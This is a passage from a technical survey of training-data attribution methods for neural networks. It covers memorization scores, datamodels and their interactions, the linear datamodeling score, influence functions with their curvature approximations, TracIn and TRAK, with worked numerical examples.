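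Feldman and Zhang's estimates come from the difference of means, the method that predicted new networks' outputs poorly in the comparison with LASSO. It can still detect large effects of individual images. On CIFAR-100, about 2,800 networks were trained on a given image and 1,200 weren't, so the standard error of the image's estimated effect is at most about 0.017, which makes an effect of 0.15 easy to detect. But predicting a network's output requires adding up tens of thousands of these estimates, and their combined error makes the total unreliable.

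*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the score can miss memorized images that have a near-duplicate in the training set. If either image is enough for the network to learn the label, removing one has no effect while the other is present. When each subset contains 70% of the training data, the second image is in about 70% of the subsets that lack the first, so neither can score much above 0.3, however thoroughly the network has memorized them.

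*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models to add up digits in images, where 9 was known in advance to be the rare digit, and measured memorization as a difference in loss. Examples containing a 9 had an average score of 2.41, but the highest was 80.38 and the standard deviation was 7.54, so a few examples contributed much of the average.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on the subsets. The number of images with a score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, so most of the memorization had evidently happened in the earlier layers. This may help explain why influence functions, which Ilyas and colleagues applied only to the last layer, did badly in the brittleness test.

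### Coefficients as a description of an image

The 50,000 coefficients of a CIFAR-10 datamodel can also describe its target test image. If two test images have similar coefficients, predictions on them depend on the same training images in similar ways. Ilyas and colleagues call each image's list of coefficients its datamodel embedding.

Clustering the images within each CIFAR-10 class by the similarity of their embeddings produced groups whose members shared distinctive visual features. That alone is weak evidence, since people are good at seeing patterns in any set of pictures. A stronger test used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each direction has a weight for every training image, and each test image has a position along it.

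If a direction reflects something real about how networks learn, removing the training images with the largest positive weights should worsen predictions on the test images at the positive end. The researchers tried this with three directions picked at random from the top 50. The average margin fell for the 100 test images at the positive end and rose for the 100 at the negative end, but barely changed across the whole test set. Removing the images with the most negative weights had the opposite effect.

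Ten directions account for at least 90% of the variance of embeddings taken from a network's internal representation, while 500 directions account for only about half of the variance of datamodel embeddings. Ilyas and colleagues take this as a sign that datamodel embeddings are richer. Noise in the estimated coefficients would also spread the variance over many directions, so the comparison probably overstates the difference. But noise can't explain all of it, because even the 76th direction separated images with a recognizable shared feature.

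### Comparing two learning algorithms

Datamodel embeddings also make it possible to compare learning algorithms, because a given coefficient always refers to the same training image. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, developed a method for this:

1. Fit datamodels for both algorithms on the same training set, and scale each list of coefficients to length 1.
2. For each test image, subtract from the first algorithm's coefficients the part that points in the same direction as the second's.
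3. Run PCA on what is left, and look at the test images that lie furthest along each direction.
4. Guess what feature those images share, add it to other images, and measure how networks from each algorithm respond.

Suppose only two training images, a close-up of a spider and a picture of a web, matter for a test photo of a spider. The first algorithm's coefficients are (0.6, 0.8) and the second's are (1, 0). The part of the first vector that points in the direction of the second is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), so the difference is that the first algorithm also depends on the web picture.

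Shah and colleagues compared training with and without data augmentation, which means randomly cropping and flipping the images, on photos of 17 kinds of animals. They also compared training from scratch with starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, using a dataset of land birds and water birds. In a third comparison, they varied the learning rate and batch size on CIFAR-10.

| Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Feature added | Class | Change in confidence, A | Change in confidence, B |
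|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | Without | Spider web | Spider | +11% | +1% |
| With augmentation | Without | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% | +2% |
| From scratch | Pre-trained | Yellow patch | Land bird | +12% | −4% |
| From scratch | Pre-trained | Human face | Land bird | −1% | +4% |
| Low learning rate, large batches | High rate, small batches | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14% | +9% |
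| Low learning rate, large batches | High rate, small batches | Two rectangles | Truck | +7% | +2% |

Each figure is an average over the test images and 500 networks. The size of each difference depends on how strong or large the added feature is. The paper gives the spider-web effect inconsistently, as 11%, 13% and 15% in different places, but the direction of the differences is the same throughout.

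Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%, but it also made networks more likely to label an image as a spider if it contained a web. Pre-training removed one misleading cue, the color yellow, and introduced another, human faces. Accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed either change.

The last step makes these findings fairly robust, because it tests the feature directly on trained networks. If the datamodels were misleading or the researchers guessed wrong, the added feature would probably affect both kinds of network equally. However, the method isn't guaranteed to find every difference, and it takes a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 networks per algorithm for the animal photos and 50,000 per algorithm for each of the other two comparisons, though they recovered similar datamodels with a tenth as many.

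## When the effects of training examples add up and when they do not

Linear datamodels, which add up the effects of individual training images, predicted the effects of removing up to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images with a correlation of 0.96. This is surprising because each gradient step depends on all the steps before it, so the effect of one image could in principle depend on every other image in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues left open why a sum predicts the result of training so well.

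*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) partly explains when the effects of training examples add up. It applies harmonic analysis, which splits a function into simple, uncorrelated pieces, to the function that maps a training subset to a model output. The analysis makes no assumptions about the network or the optimizer.

### Single, pair and higher terms

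Suppose each training example enters the subset independently with probability p. (Ilyas and colleagues fixed the size of their subsets instead, but with tens of thousands of examples this makes little difference to the coefficients.) Let f be the model output for a given subset, averaged over enough training runs that the random seed no longer matters. For each example i, rescale its entry in the inclusion vector, zᵢ, to

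uᵢ = (zᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p)),

which has mean 0 and variance 1 over random subsets. Every function on subsets then has exactly one expansion of the form

f = c₀ + Σ cᵢuᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖuᵢuⱼuₖ + …

The constant c₀ is the average output. The single terms are the additive part, and the pair, triple and higher terms are interactions. There are as many terms as subsets, so the expansion is exact. Because the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of f is the sum of all the squared coefficients except c₀². A term's weight is its squared coefficient.

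For example, suppose photos A and B are near-copies, and a network gets the husky right if it trained on either one. Let the output be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At p = 1/2, u is +1 for a photo in the subset and −1 for a photo outside it, and the expansion is

f = 3/4 + (1/4)u_A + (1/4)u_B − (1/4)u_A u_B.

With both photos this gives 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1, and with neither it gives 3/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The three terms after the constant each have a weight of 1/16, so the interaction accounts for a third of the variance.

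The best linear datamodel is the one that least squares would reach with unlimited networks and no penalty. Saunshi and colleagues proved that each training example's coefficient in this datamodel is its average effect over random subsets of the other examples. They also proved that the datamodel's mean squared error is the total weight of the terms for pairs and larger groups of training examples. In the example, no linear datamodel can explain more than two-thirds of the variance, however many networks are used to fit it.

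Their analysis covers the L1 penalty too. With unlimited networks, it moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero.

### Duplicates and complements

Adding photo A helps only if its duplicate B is missing, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the average effect of each photo, which is its coefficient, is 1 − p.

At p = 1/2 the best linear fit is 1/4 + (1/2)z_A + (1/2)z_B. It predicts 0.25 with neither photo, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, while the true values are 0, 1 and 1. The fit correctly predicts that removing both photos lowers the output by 1, but it also predicts that removing only one lowers the output by 0.5, when the output doesn't change.

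Leave-one-out scores on the full data, by contrast, are both zero, which is correct for removing either example alone but misses the effect of removing both.

Now suppose the network needs both photos, perhaps because each provides half of the necessary information. Adding A then helps only if B is present, so each coefficient is p. Removing either photo alone causes a drop of 1, so adding the two leave-one-out effects predicts a drop of 2 when both are removed, twice the true drop.

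| p | Duplicates: coefficient | Duplicates: variance missed by linear fit | Complements: coefficient | Complements: variance missed by linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 0.9 | 5% |

In general, the share of variance missed is p/(2 − p) for duplicates and (1 − p)/(1 + p) for complements. At p = 1/2 the two cases have the same coefficients but different intercepts (1/4 for duplicates, −1/4 for complements), so we can't tell from a coefficient of 0.5 whether A is a duplicate or a complement. Fitting at two values of p would distinguish them, because as p rises the coefficient falls for duplicates and rises for complements.

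The subsampling fraction p therefore affects attribution scores and can change how examples rank. If a third photo, C, always adds 0.3, duplicate A ranks above it at p = 0.5 and below it at p = 0.9. This may be why Ilyas and colleagues found one test image whose near-duplicates had large coefficients at p = 0.1 but not at p = 0.5.

Heidari and colleagues show that several well-known scores can be computed from one curve, the average effect of an example plotted against p. The leave-one-out effect is the curve's value at p = 1. The Banzhaf value, a score from game theory, is its value at p = 1/2, and the better-known Shapley value is its average over all p from 0 to 1. For duplicates, the three scores are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and for complements they are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If the output is additive, the curve is flat and all three agree. Otherwise, attribution methods can disagree even when each one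 estimates its own target perfectly.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derived an approximate formula for larger training sets. Rearranged slightly, it is

coefficient of i ≈ gᵢ − (1 − p) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ − Hᵢᵢ/2,

where the sum runs over all j other than i. Here gᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weight of example i, taken at the full training set, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative for i and j, which measures how strongly they interact. The formula assumes that third-order effects are small. Duplicates have g = 0 and H_AB = −1, which gives 1 − p, and complements have g = 1 and H_AB = 1, which gives p.

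Influence functions estimate gᵢ alone, so they should agree with datamodel coefficients when examples hardly interact. Interactions should make the two differ more as p falls. In a small classification problem where the output was nearly additive, Zhang and colleagues found that leave-one-out effects had a correlation of 0.97 with influence functions and 0.98 with a linear datamodel.

### Noise stability

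The expansion doesn't explain why the higher terms should be small for a deep network. There are too many to measure one by one, but Saunshi and colleagues showed how to bound their total weight using noise stability, which measures how similar the outputs are for two overlapping training sets.

To build such a pair, draw a random subset z. Then go through the examples, and for each one either keep its status (in or out) with probability ρ or redraw it, so that it is in with probability p. Call the result z′. At p = 1/2 and ρ = 0.1, about 55% of the examples in z are also in z′, compared with 50% for two unrelated subsets. The normalized noise stability is

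h̄(ρ) = E[f(z)f(z′)] / E[f(z)²],

and the bound is

(weight of pair and higher terms) / (weight of all terms) ≤ (1 − h̄(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²).

If h̄(0.1) is 0.95, for instance, interactions have at most 0.05/0.99, or about 5%, of the total weight.

The bound holds because a term involving k examples contributes only ρᵏ times its weight to the numerator of h̄. Terms involving two or more examples contribute at most ρ² times their weight, so if they had much of the total weight, h̄ could not be close to 1.

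Intuitively, stability should be high because two overlapping subsets share a common core and differ only in their random extras. As the training set grows, networks trained on the two subsets should behave more and more alike on a test image.

To test this, Saunshi and colleagues took 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained networks on random halves of them. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks per subset, or 36,000 networks in all. They examined the margins of 1,000 test images, and about 44% had a noise stability above 0.9.

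They also made a sharper estimate by measuring stability at several values of ρ and fitting a polynomial to the results, since the weight of the terms of order k is the coefficient of ρᵏ. The number of networks needed depends on the desired precision, not on the number of training examples. By this estimate, interactions had less than a tenth of the total weight for almost half of the images. The fit was good when networks were confidently right or wrong on average, and much worse for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

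These results are weaker evidence for additivity than they seem, because the total weight includes the constant term. Suppose an image has an average margin of 5, with a variance of 1 across subsets. The total weight is 25 + 1 = 26, so even if interactions caused all of the variation, their share would be only about 4%. If the average margin were zero and the variation were the same, their share would be 100%. The poor fit near the decision boundary is therefore at least partly due to the small constant term there. Similarly, at the values of ρ used here, stability can exceed 0.9 only if the margin's standard deviation is less than about two-fifths of its average. The researchers point out that a constant function counts as linear under their bound, and they left the pattern near the decision boundary to future work.

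A more direct measure of additivity is the share of variance that a sum of the training examples' effects can explain. Earlier, we combined two separate studies to estimate that a linear datamodel's correlation with noise-free CIFAR-10 margins was roughly 0.67. Squaring this suggests an additive share of about 45% or more for a typical image. The share may be higher than 45% because errors in the estimated coefficients also lower the correlation.

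The share of variance due to interactions can change a great deal during training. Heidari and colleagues divided a set of arithmetic expressions into eight groups, trained a model on each of the 256 combinations with three seeds, and tested the models every two epochs. The share reached about 66% during training but was about 22% at the end. Two groups that both held expressions with five operators helped each other around the time the models learned the task, but were redundant by the end of training.

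### Thresholds, and why the margin helps

Interactions that have little weight over random subsets can still matter a great deal in a targeted removal. Saunshi and colleagues bounded the error that interactions can add when a linear datamodel predicts the average effect of removing a group of m examples. The bound is the square root of the interaction weight, multiplied by (1 − p)^(−m/2). At p = 1/2, this multiplier is 32 for ten examples and 2^640 for 1,280, so the bound clearly doesn't explain the correlation of 0.96.

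They also constructed a case in which additivity fails badly. The network gets the target right if its training set contains more than half of a certain group of related pictures, and wrong otherwise. If the group has 11 pictures, the network needs at least six. One picture matters only when exactly five of the other ten are present. At p = 0.9 the probability of this is about 0.0015, so the 11 coefficients add up to 0.016, but removing all 11 pictures lowers the output by 1. At p = 0.5 the coefficients add up to 2.7, which is higher than the true effect. When p is above 1/2, the ratio of a group's true effect to the sum of its members' effects grows exponentially with the size of the group.

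Using the margin may avoid much of this problem. Once a network has seen enough similar pictures, the probability is close to 1 and further pictures hardly change it, but the margin keeps growing. Suppose each related picture adds 2 to the log-odds of the correct class, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all the other classes. Starting from even odds, three pictures raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, then 0.98, then 0.998. Each picture adds less to the probability than the one before, although the effects on the log-odds add up exactly.

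With two classes the log-odds equal the margin, and with more classes they are closely related. Besides the statistical reasons Ilyas and colleagues gave, this may help explain why they got better predictions from the margin than from correctness. But this explanation depends on an assumed curve, and Saunshi and colleagues didn't test whether real networks follow it.

The shape of the loss surface may also affect whether the effects of training examples add up. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and tracked how sharply its loss curved around the current weights. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the curvature kept increasing, and the LDS of a linear datamodel eventually fell to 0.01. With two training methods that favor flatter regions, the LDS stayed roughly constant.

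### Datamodels that include interactions

The obvious way to extend a linear datamodel is to make it a polynomial, with a coefficient for each pair of examples and perhaps each triple. The number of coefficients grows quickly, since even 24 groups of data have 276 pairs and 2,024 triples.

A kernel datamodel predicts the output for a new subset as a weighted sum over the subsets already tried, giving more weight to similar ones. It has no explicit interaction terms. Zhang and colleagues measure the similarity of two subsets as exp(−γd), which they call a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Here d is the number of items in only one of the two subsets, and γ sets how fast similarity falls as d grows.

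In their tests, the kernel raised the rank correlation between predicted and true outcomes from 0.18 to 0.30 on modular addition, and from 0.76 to 0.80 when the units were ten robot tasks. On a coin-flip reasoning task, where the units were examples in a language model's prompt, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.54. To avoid retraining for every subset, they used the gradients of one pretrained model to approximate the outcomes needed for fitting.

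In October 2026, Heidari and colleagues introduced tensor network datamodels, which can represent interactions among many groups with few parameters. The simplest version, called CP, is a sum of R products:

prediction = Σᵣ (αᵣ₁ + βᵣ₁z₁)(αᵣ₂ + βᵣ₂z₂) … (αᵣ_d + βᵣ_d z_d),

where r runs from 1 to R and d is the number of groups. A single product can express the requirement that all d groups be present, an interaction of the highest possible order.

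Suppose a question requires two facts, and groups 1 to 3 each teach one of them while groups 4 to 6 each teach the other. The model answers correctly if it has at least one group of each kind:

f = [1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)] × [1 − (1 − z₄)(1 − z₅)(1 − z₆)].

As an ordinary polynomial this has 49 terms, including one that involves all six groups. A polynomial that stops at pairs or triples can't represent it. As a sum of products it needs only four, because each bracket is a difference of two products. With 24 groups in total, four products take 192 parameters. (The other main version, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one per group. It works best when related groups are next to each other in the chain.)

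The researchers tested these datamodels on a reasoning task with this structure. A small transformer had to start from a number and apply three relations in turn, each of which adds a fixed amount modulo 31. Background data taught one of the relations, and three interchangeable groups taught each of the other two. The task had 24 groups and ten sequences of relations in total. For each subset of groups, they trained a transformer from scratch and recorded the log-probability of the correct final answer.

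| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error when removing a whole relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Polynomial, up to pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Polynomial, up to triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The middle columns give squared error on new random subsets as a share of the variance. With 1,024 subsets (0.0061% of all possible ones), the tensor train's error was 89% lower than the linear datamodel's. The last column gives the typical error, in log-probability, in predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach one relation. Including triples made this error larger than the linear datamodel's, even though it halved the error on random subsets. When only one group was removed, the tensor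 train did no better than a predictor that used only the number of groups (0.559 against 0.556), because the two remaining copies make the true effect close to zero.

The researchers designed this task to contain strong interactions, so it shows how large the gain can be rather than how large it usually is. In the test on factual associations described earlier, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on combinations of ten groups of four documents each. R², the share of variance explained, rose only from 0.579 for the linear datamodel to 0.668 for a single CP model (standard deviations 0.048 and 0.084 across 15 data splits). Adding pairs to the linear datamodel didn't help (0.565), while averaging several CP models raised R² to 0.734. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model to sort news articles by topic, polynomials and kernels recovered the groups' contributions better than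 tensor networks did across most of the range of sample sizes.

All of these retraining experiments used between 8 and 24 groups of data, not thousands of single examples. The largest test had 500 units, but they were candidate examples for a prompt, so no retraining was needed, and each prompt held only four. On grade-school math problems, the linear datamodel's error was 0.285, the CP model's 0.276 and the kernel's 0.265. It's unclear how much a nonlinear datamodel would gain on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

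### What the linear datamodeling score can't detect

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions made by adding up fixed scores for training examples, so a method can do badly because its scores are poor or because no set of fixed scores would do well.

Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups. The output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the values for every pair of groups sum to 1/2. But four of the six pairs give an output of 1, and the other two (groups 1 and 2, or groups 3 and 4) give 0. The summed scores can't rank the pairs, and the LDS is undefined, even though the Shapley values are exactly right.

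The same problem arises in their retraining experiments. On a reasoning task with eight groups, they compared each datamodel's direct predictions for a subset with the sums of its Shapley values:

| Datamodel | Rank correlation, direct predictions | Rank correlation, summed scores (LDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Polynomial, up to pairs | 0.730 | 0.377 |
| RBF kernel | 0.738 | 0.386 |
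| Tensor train | 0.697 | 0.358 |

The nonlinear datamodels predicted the outcomes about twice as well as the linear one, but judged by the LDS all four look nearly the same. (The correlations that Zhang and colleagues report for their kernel come from direct predictions, so they don't have this problem.)

The random subsets used for the LDS can also hide a large effect. Suppose an image generator learned to draw cats from 1,000 training pictures and needs only 100 of them. A random half of the data contains about 500 cat pictures, give or take 16, so the generator can draw cats whichever half it trained on. The measured outputs then vary only for other reasons, and scores that correctly identify the cat pictures don't get a higher LDS for doing so. Removing all 1,000 would show that they matter. Something similar happened with the label that Lin and colleagues planted with poisoned images.

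*Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for not using the LDS to evaluate concept attribution in image generators, and credits the point to earlier work on a method called Concept-TRAK. The paper accepts the LDS for questions about a single numerical output. For concepts, it instead uses the share of top-ranked training images that contain the concept, which measures whether the images are relevant but not whether they influenced the model.

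Targeted removal avoids both problems. In a separate experiment, the same researchers retrained a generator after deleting every picture in one of two painting styles, and compared it with one retrained after deleting the same number of pictures at random. Deleting either style raised the generator's error on that style, relative to its error on the other, by more than random deletion did.

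## Estimating effects without retraining: influence functions and TRAK

Most of the datamodels described so far need hundreds or thousands of training runs, but an influence function needs only one trained model. It uses derivatives to estimate how the model's output would change if a training example had slightly less weight, then extrapolates to removing the example.

### The derivation

Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize R(θ), the average loss over n examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/n removes z completely. The parameters shift by some amount Δ, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive as follows:

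1. At the new minimum, the gradient of the new objective is zero, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
2. If ε is small, Δ is small too, and a first-order approximation around θ̂ gives ∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + (H + εH_z)Δ ≈ 0. Here H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of its second derivatives, and H_z is the Hessian of the loss on z alone.
3. Since θ̂ minimizes R, ∇R(θ̂) is zero. The term εH_zΔ is a product of two small quantities, so drop it.
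4. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

With ε = −1/n, the parameters move by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying by the gradient of the model output f gives the predicted effect of removing z:

change in output ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves sharply in the direction that reduces the loss on z fastest, moving the parameters that way would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, so z has little influence.

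Consider a model with one parameter, θ, that estimates the mean of some numbers. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², which has gradient θ − x and second derivative 1. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the fitted value θ̂ is their mean, 4. The influence function predicts that removing the 10 changes θ̂ by (1/4)(4 − 10) = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimate has the right sign, but its magnitude is a quarter too small.

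With more data, the error is usually much smaller. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a misclassified test image, they retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They also showed that, in a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s, leaving out the Hessian made every training image of a 7 look helpful for a test image of a 7, when many of them were harmful.

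Influence functions can also help debug models. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from its training data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. When Koh and Liang used influence functions to examine one of those errors, they found that the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training patient. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

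### A systematic underestimate

The error in the mean example comes from the term dropped in step 3. Removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature, a quarter of the total. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining three-quarters gives −2, the exact answer.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies this correction to each example separately and adds up the results. For logistic regression and similar models, this means dividing the influence of example i by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in the direction it affects. Since the divisor is less than 1, uncorrected influence functions underestimate the effect.

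Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to four points, and the fitted slope is 1. The leverage of a point is its x² divided by the sum of x² over all four points.

| Point | x | y | Leverage | Predicted change in slope | Rescaled | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
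| D | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the ordinary influence function, B matters more than A. In fact, removing A changes the slope almost three times as much.

In linear regression without regularization, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so the underestimate is minor when examples far outnumber parameters but can be severe otherwise. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled predictions were close to the true effect on most of the datasets.

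If every example has about the same leverage, the correction multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Rubinstein and Hopkins think this is why influence functions often rank groups of examples well even when their predictions are far too small. It also means the LDS can't detect that the predictions are too small. On photos of cats and dogs, however, the ranking was wrong too.

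Rescaling each example's effect doesn't fully correct the estimate for removing several. In the mean example, the rescaled effects of removing the 10 and the 3 are −2 and +0.33, which add up to −1.67, but the true effect of removing both is −2.5. Rubinstein and Hopkins's error bound assumes that different examples affect the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, which isn't true of near-duplicates. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) instead adds a second-order term for the whole group. This improved predictions for linear models, but the estimated effect of a group is no longer a sum of individual scores.

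### What breaks in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. A deep network's loss usually has many minima, and in some directions it is flat or curves downward. Flat directions make H non-invertible, and downward curvature can give an influence the wrong sign. Training also tends to stop before reaching a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) isn't zero and step 3 fails.

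The Hessian is also too big. For a network with ten million parameters, it has 100 trillion entries.

The usual fix for the first two problems is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, and add damping. G ignores the curvature of the network itself and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. For common losses, G has no negative curvature. Damping adds a small positive number λ to every diagonal entry of G, so that even flat directions have some curvature. The estimator then uses (G + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹.

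Koh and Liang tried damping the ordinary Hessian on a convolutional network that hadn't converged. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. However, the network had only 2,616 parameters, they tested only the 100 most influential images, and they retrained from the existing weights rather than from scratch.

### The question influence functions answer

Retraining from the existing weights turns out to matter a great deal. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

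1. Influence functions describe small movements away from the trained weights, while retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
2. Damping penalizes movement away from the trained weights.
3. If training stopped early, retraining from the trained weights mostly shows the effect of training for longer.
4. The estimator replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. It solves the equations involving the Hessian only approximately.

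Bae and colleagues regard only the last two as errors. The first three arise because the estimator answers a different question, which they write as an optimization problem called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained weights θˢ, it finds the θ that minimizes

(average change in predictions on the training data) − (1/n)L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term uses the Bregman divergence to measure how far the predictions have moved. The PBRF lets the model fit z worse while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were.

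To test this, they removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of ground truth. The correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits were:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
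| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals per network, a correlation near zero could easily be off by 0.2, so the differences within the first two columns don't mean much. The contrast with the last column is far too large to be chance, although rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, including 0.52 for LeNet. Noise between training runs probably explains some of the failure to predict retraining, but these results still give no reason to trust influence functions to predict the results of retraining.

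Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabeled or influential examples, and that it usefully excludes the effect of extra training. But a company that deletes a customer's records and retrains will get the retrained model, not the PBRF. Bae and colleagues also found that the error in the straight-line approximation to the PBRF rose sharply as they removed more examples.

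### Approximating the curvature

Even with damping, a matrix with 100 trillion entries is too large to invert. But the formula uses only the product of the inverse and the target's gradient. Once we have that product, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product.

Koh and Liang computed the product with LiSSA, an algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. To solve Hr = v, LiSSA starts with r = v and keeps replacing r with v + r − Hr. If H is the number 0.5 and v is 1, the values of r are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the answer of 2. In a real network, each step uses a random sample of the data, and the method can take thousands of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi say it still requires a lot of computation.

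EK-FAC avoids the repetition by giving the matrix a simpler structure. It treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature that involves two layers at once. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC's predecessor, K-FAC, assumes that these vectors are statistically independent, so it can replace the layer's Gauss-Newton matrix with two small matrices, A for the inputs and Y for the output gradients. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while A and Y have two million in total.

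The E in EK-FAC stands for "eigenvalue-corrected". The eigenvectors of A and Y define a new basis for the layer's weights. K-FAC approximates the curvature along each basis direction as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of Y, while EK-FAC uses the average squared gradient along that direction. To apply the damped inverse, EK-FAC rotates a vector into this basis, divides each entry by λ plus the curvature along its direction, and rotates the result back.

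Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC is much more accurate than LiSSA for large models. But their analysis assumes that EK-FAC has the right directions and gets only the curvatures wrong. EK-FAC's structural simplifications can also make the directions wrong, and running it for longer won't fix that, whereas LiSSA's error shrinks with more steps. It's also unclear how much the eigenvalue correction helps attribution. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found no clear benefit when they tried it with compressed gradients on GPT-2-type models. Still, approximations like EK-FAC made influence functions practical for large language models.

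### TracIn: comparing gradients during training

TracIn, introduced by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, estimates a training example's influence from gradients, without a Hessian. One step of gradient descent on example z, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ). To first order, this changes the target's loss by −η times the dot product of the loss gradients for z and the target. If η is 0.1 and the dot product is 3, the step lowers the target's loss by about 0.3. TracIn sums η times this dot product over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

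TracIn therefore doesn't assume that training converged or that the loss is convex. But it ignores how a step on one example changes the gradients at every later step. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while many networks are trained with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports that a related method that follows the training run is significantly more accurate in four settings when its formula matches AdamW.

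### How TRAK works

In 2023, Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, a five-step method that approximates a deep network with a logistic regression and then applies a formula known to work well for logistic regression.

TRAK measures the network's output on an example as the log-odds of the correct class, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. The usual classification loss is then exactly log(1 + e^(−f)), the loss of a logistic regression. TRAK approximates f as a linear function of the weights around their trained values, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose input for each example is the gradient of f with respect to the weights, instead of the image.

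A gradient has one entry per weight, often many millions. TRAK projects each gradient down to k entries, where k might be 4,000, by multiplying it by a random matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.

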